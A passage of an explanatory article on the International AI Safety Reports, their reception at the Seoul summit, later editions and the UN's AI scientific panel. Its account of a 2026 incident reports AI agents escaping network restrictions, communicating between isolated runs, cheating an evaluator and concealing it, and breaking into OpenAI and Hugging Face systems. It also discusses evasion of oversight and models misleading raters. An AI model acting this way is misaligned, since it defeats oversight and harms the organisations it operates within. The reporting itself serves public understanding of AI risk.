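People who hold the first and third views may not be far apart on probability. They differ over whether a small chance of enormous harm should influence policy, and here severity, the other half of the definition of risk, matters. The report could not settle the dispute because there was no agreed way to estimate the likelihood. Several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it did not mention loss of control. The report also cautioned that opinions cannot replace research.

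### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most important evidence in the dispute came two years later. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for several days.

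The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident in a September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief describes it as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Because Bengio also chaired the interim report, the brief is not a fully independent check on it.

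*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the UN's AI panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a technical one and neglected corporate liability. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that talk of "rogue" agents could hinder the official investigations, including those by a US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission.

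The two readings are compatible. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected basic cybersecurity. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they cheated an evaluator and concealed it. Their training more likely caused that behavior. OpenAI was responsible for both the training and the security, so a technical diagnosis doesn't necessarily excuse the company.

By the interim report's definition this was not a loss of control, because people stopped the agents once they knew. The old consensus was probably right about the models of 2024, but nobody can now extend it to the agents of 2026. Sceptics can no longer argue, as some did, that developers are making little progress towards the kind of system others feared. The likelihood of a severe loss of control is as uncertain as before, and the panel's brief does not estimate how probable one is or when it might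 happen.

### Systemic risks and what makes every risk worse

The report covered several systemic risks. One estimate was that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, though many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. A few Western countries and China did most of the research, which could widen the gap with poorer countries. Only a few companies could afford to build leading models, so a flaw in one model could disrupt many banks or hospitals at once. The largest training run of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If that tripled every year, the largest run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours, over half of what all US data centres used in 2022. Models can also leak personal information from their training data, and uncertainty about copyright discourages developers from disclosing what that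 data contains.

The report separated all these risks from cross-cutting risk factors, which are conditions that make several risks more likely or more severe. It listed seven technical and four societal factors, which fall into five groups.

| Problem | Risk factors |
|---|---|
| Technical: nobody can be sure what a system will do | too many possible uses to test; poor understanding of how models work inside; immature methods of risk assessment |
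| Technical: developers cannot fully control behaviour | systems that act on unintended goals; harmful behaviour that persists despite attempts to fix it |
| Technical: harm can outrun human intervention | rapid release to very large numbers of users; growing autonomy |
| Societal: weak incentives for safety | competition for market share |
| Societal: weak enforcement | regulation that lags behind the technology; unclear legal liability; difficulty of tracking how people train and use models |

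Competition matters so much because a leading model is very expensive to develop but cheap to distribute, so the company with the best one can quickly capture much of the market. A company that delays a release for more safety work may lose that chance. Mistakes are also harder to undo when models spread quickly. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, and there is no practical way to recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

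The interim report described the agents of 2024 as unreliable at complex tasks but improving quickly. On two difficult tests, their accuracy had risen by factors of 2.2 and 7.1 within a few months. The report concluded that agents needed careful monitoring, and the events of 2026 support that conclusion.

### Why no safeguard could prove a system safe

The main method of making a model behave as intended was human feedback. People write examples of good answers or rate the model's own answers, and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The model therefore picks up its raters' errors and biases. There is also very little feedback compared with the trillions of pieces of data used earlier in training, so it may not remove harmful knowledge the model already has. Nobody knew how people could reliably judge the work of a system more capable than themselves.

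Developers also used adversarial training, in which they constructed attacks that made a model misbehave and then trained it to handle them properly. This usually worked only against the kinds of attack that developers had thought of. There are far too many possible inputs to search them all, and attackers could typically find a new attack that worked with low to moderate effort. Sometimes the training made a language model more vulnerable to other attacks.

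Other safeguards concern the decision to release a model. In aviation and medical devices, developers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their product stays below a maximum level of risk set by the regulator. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the regulator needs enough expertise to find gaps in the argument, and safety cases often leave out important risks. Some AI companies had voluntarily adopted capability thresholds, which commit them to specific protections if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. A company can set these thresholds before any model reaches them, but it was unknown whether they keep risk acceptably low.

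Since every method had weaknesses, the report suggested defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection that fail in different ways. If each of three independent layers misses one attack in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But the extra layers don't help against a technique that defeats all of them.

Some safeguards work after release. Software can flag unusual behaviour and block harmful requests or answers, and a person can approve important decisions, though this is impractical in a chat service with millions of users. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark content as AI-generated, deter careless users, but moderately skilled users can remove them. Fairness was difficult to define. For example, COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was biased against African Americans by some measures and not by others. Developers can protect privacy by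 training on less sensitive data, but technical tools for protecting the data they do use were hard to scale to large models.

The methods the report reviewed, including spot checks and interpretability, could not establish that a system would never do a given harmful thing. Some researchers were working on AI that would be safe by design, with mathematical guarantees, but they could not yet provide useful guarantees for general-purpose models. Developers could not even rule out any single overtly harmful behaviour in foreseeable situations.

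Safeguards have improved since then, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says they are not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel also says it is an open question whether today's protections will work against agents that can understand them and plan around them. This matters for defence in depth because such an agent could look for a single trick that defeats every layer.

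## Reception in Seoul and the reports that followed

The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024 and presented it at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May. Diplomats usually settle most of the wording of summit agreements in advance, so the findings probably came too late to shape much of what governments signed in Seoul, although members of the Expert Advisory Panel had already seen drafts.

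### What governments agreed in Seoul

The summit produced three texts, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. They mentioned the report only in its annex, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). There they affirmed their intention to "leverage and promote common scientific understandings" through assessments such as this one, and to let these guide their policies "where appropriate".

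The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed a longer statement. They "note the publication" of the interim report, promise to work together on future reports about AI risk and look forward to the final version. In diplomatic language, noting a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. Brazil, China and Ireland had each nominated a panel member but are not among the 27 countries. The EU's signature partly makes up for Ireland's absence, but no signatory represents China, whose participation was one of the main reasons the report mattered.

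The documented use of the report in Seoul was limited to one acknowledgement and one statement of intent, and neither the leaders nor the ministers based a policy on a particular finding. The ministers took up several of the report's subjects. They recognised that a model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and they wanted more data on highly capable AI agents. They also planned to identify thresholds at which risks become severe, with proposals to follow before the next summit in France. But they also named chemical weapons, which the interim report had left out, so they must also have drawn on other advice.

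### Praise, press coverage and objections

The UK government's launch press release was much warmer. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, predicted that the work would "play a substantial role" in the Seoul discussions. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist and Spain's nominee to the panel, called the report the most comprehensive and balanced view so far of the risks. The government quoted 13 experts besides Bengio, but all of them had worked on the report as writers, advisers or panel members, so their comments don't show what outsiders thought.

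In the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair presented the interim report as one of three "products", alongside testing software and a round of model tests. This account was not independent either, since AISI ran the interim report's Secretariat and Bengio sat on AISI's advisory board.

Some of the press led with the experts' disagreements, including Computer Weekly in *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The government had already stressed a "lack of universal agreement" in its press release, and the magazine took that phrase and all its quotations from the release. The coverage shows how the government presented the report more than how independent readers judged it.

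People who supported the project raised more substantial objections. Seoighe, the Irish panel member, thought the report too negative and too narrow. Pouget and colleagues also thought it too narrow. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, praised it as "brave and insightful" but hoped later editions would give more room to First Nations voices.

Bengio and the other writers answered some of these points in the next edition. They had already written in 2024 that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. In 2025 they made this a key finding under the heading "AI does not happen to us", and acknowledged that uncertainty can lead to fatalism, a concern close to Seoighe's. As Bengio had promised, they also expanded the discussion of the global AI divide, from about one page to four, and of the environment, from about one page to eleven. They still left the benefits of AI out of scope, though they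 called them "vast".

### From 75 contributors to 96

In May 2024 the UK government expected the final report by the end of the year. The writers considered evidence published before 5 December, and Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025) released the *International AI Safety Report* on 29 January 2025. It was a month late but met the more important deadline, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. Leaders had already used the new title in the Seoul annex.

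The number of contributors grew from 75 to 96, mostly because the writing group expanded from 16 people to 29. One of the new writers was Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who works with Narayanan and shares his scepticism about exaggerated claims for AI. The number of senior advisers rose from 26 to 32, and they now included the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned that AI could threaten human existence. The panel gained one member, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Claire Dennis, a lead author of the critique by Pouget and colleagues, joined the Secretariat.

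Bengio had kept companies out of the drafting in 2024, but 14 reviewed the text of the January 2025 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not listed as a reviewer. Nineteen civil society bodies also took part, including the Royal Society, RAND and the Indigenous-led Australian firm Old Ways, New. Bengio credited the reviewers with making the report more comprehensive. The companies had an interest in how the report described their products, but they also knew things about those products that nobody else did.

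The 2024 interim report listed six "criteria" for a high-quality source, but many of its own references did not meet them. The 2025 report quietly corrected this by calling the items "indicators", while keeping the list almost word for word.

### AI agents and reasoning models

The interim report described AI agents as improving quickly but unreliable at complex tasks, and treated step-by-step reasoning as one of several inexpensive ways to improve a trained model. Both subjects were central to the January 2025 report. Companies were by then making large efforts to build agents, and the writers expected agents to bring "new, significant challenges" for managing risk. Users might not know what their own agents were doing, attackers might hijack them, and agents might interact with one another in unforeseen ways. The writers still considered most agents too unreliable for widespread use.

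The evidence on reasoning was stronger. Developers had found that models do better when they can use more computing power on each problem, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning and improving on their first attempt. The later report called this "inference scaling". It had helped models reach expert level on some tests of science and programming since May, and it gave developers a second way to make progress if larger training runs stopped producing gains. The later report still projected growth in those runs. It replaced the interim report's forecast of 40x to 100x more training compute by the end of 2026 with roughly 100x, and added a figure of 10,000x by 2030 if trends continued.

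Even this was out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had announced test results for a new reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, after the writers had finished. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that o3 had beaten many human experts on some of the hardest tests and had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well o3 handled practical, open-ended work. The writers marked several of their key findings with a dagger referring readers to this note, but their forecast still ranged from slow to extremely rapid progress.

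### Cyber and biological risk

The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI was automating sophisticated cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 found that AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored groups were exploring the use of AI to survey their targets. The change rested mainly on new research, in which some systems had found and exploited weaknesses without help and one had worked with people to discover a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The 2025 report still reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

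The assessment of biological weapons shifted further. In May 2024, the Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI had found no clear evidence that models helped people more than an internet search did. In later tests, AI in some cases wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access. One AI company responded by raising the biological risk rating of its best model from "low" to "medium".

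This bears directly on the comparison with internet search, but it concerns only written plans, and the later report noted that any real attempt would still need considerable resources and expertise. The new rating was also a company's judgement of its own product. The report added chemical weapons to its scope and warned that both dangers were difficult to assess fully because governments classify much of the relevant research.

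### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers set during training. The interim report, published by the UK government in 2024, called such models open-source and covered them in a single passage about how fast faults can spread. Many outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can download, but some can also misuse it. The report expressly gave no assessment of the overall effect.

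The January 2025 report has a separate section of about eight pages on open models. The report found that experts now broadly agreed on framing the question in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or other technology. For example, a new open model adds little risk if a search engine already gives the same dangerous advice.

This change came more from debate than from new experiments, unlike the changes on hacking and biology. The interim report had already mentioned marginal risk. People who agree on the question may still answer it differently, because the answer depends heavily on the starting point for comparison. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

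### Loss of control

In 2025 the writers again reported a broad consensus that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, and again described three views about future ones. In the third view, some experts thought loss of control deserved attention because of its severity, but the writers now described the risk as "modest-likelihood" instead of "low-likelihood", as they had in 2024. They did not explain the change in their summary, and they may have been describing the same experts' views more accurately.

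They did report "modest" progress towards the abilities an AI system would need to escape control. These included using computers without help, breaking into other systems and finding ways around human oversight. New evidence also suggested that training on human ratings could teach models to mislead people on difficult questions by making the models' errors harder to spot.

The definition of loss of control also changed. In the interim report, it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain a system even when it was clearly causing harm. The January 2025 version required a system to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", whether or not it caused harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose a looser test in September 2026. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) requires only that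 people cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Experts who disagree about how likely loss of control is may therefore be talking about different events.

### The 2025 updates and the departure of the United States

In a joint foreword to the January 2025 report, the French and British ministers for AI and technology wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". At the Paris summit about two weeks later, US Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, a US standards agency told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

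The writers found yearly reports too infrequent, so on 15 October 2025 they published a short "Key Update" on the gains from reasoning models, with new evidence that AI was becoming harder to monitor and control. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

On 3 February 2026, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) published the second full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ahead of a summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed. The EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a panel member again, but the number of countries doing so fell from 30 to 29 because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not nominate one. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

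The US Department of Commerce, whose official Saif Khan had sat on the first two panels, gave no explanation. A general change of policy is a more likely reason than dislike of the content, because Vance's speech came a year before the report and the US had also just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The report did not depend on American support, but it lost some of its value as common ground between Washington and Beijing.

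The writers also narrowed their subject to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, although critics in 2024 had asked for the opposite. Their conclusions within this narrower scope were firmer than before. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in cyber operations. They also reported that AI matched or beat experts on tests relevant to biological weapons, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. In 2024 they had said that AI's help with practical laboratory work was unstudied. The written tests fill part of that gap, though they are easier than doing the laboratory work itself.

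### The UN's scientific panel

The wider assessment that Seoighe and others had wanted came from the UN. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

| | Bletchley series, 2026 report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | agreement at the 2023 summit | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
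| Experts | more than 100, including panel members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 members from all UN regions |
| Subject | emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Main audience | the series of AI summits | the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for all 193 UN member states |

The General Assembly appoints the panel's members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve in a personal capacity, so no government has its own nominee, unlike in the Bletchley series. This should make it easier for members to speak freely, and it avoids doubt about whom a serving official represents. But it also gives governments less of a stake in the findings. The panel also answers to a body in which every country has a vote, whereas the host of the Bletchley summit chose whom to invite.

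The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights and democracy, and the safety of children. Seoighe had asked for several of these subjects in 2024.

The panel covered a broader subject but was no more optimistic. Its central warning, which it repeated in September, was that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Ressa expects people to miss out on the gains AI promises unless AI's course changes. The panel also discussed what the January 2025 report had called the "evidence dilemma". In that report's version, governments that act early may adopt measures that turn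 out to be useless, and governments that wait may act too late. The panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting.

The UN panel is one of several forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists the Geneva meeting among several held within about six weeks, and describes China's plans for a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. The panel has not formally replaced the Bletchley series, although Bengio is involved in both and they use much of the same evidence.

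The future of the older series is less certain. It has never had a permanent host institution, and AISI supplied eight of the ten named members of the Secretariat for the January 2025 report. Each main edition has come out shortly before an AI summit. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027, but it is unclear whether a third full report will be ready for it. The UN panel has a firmer timetable, with its next annual report due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. It also plans to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving issues before then.
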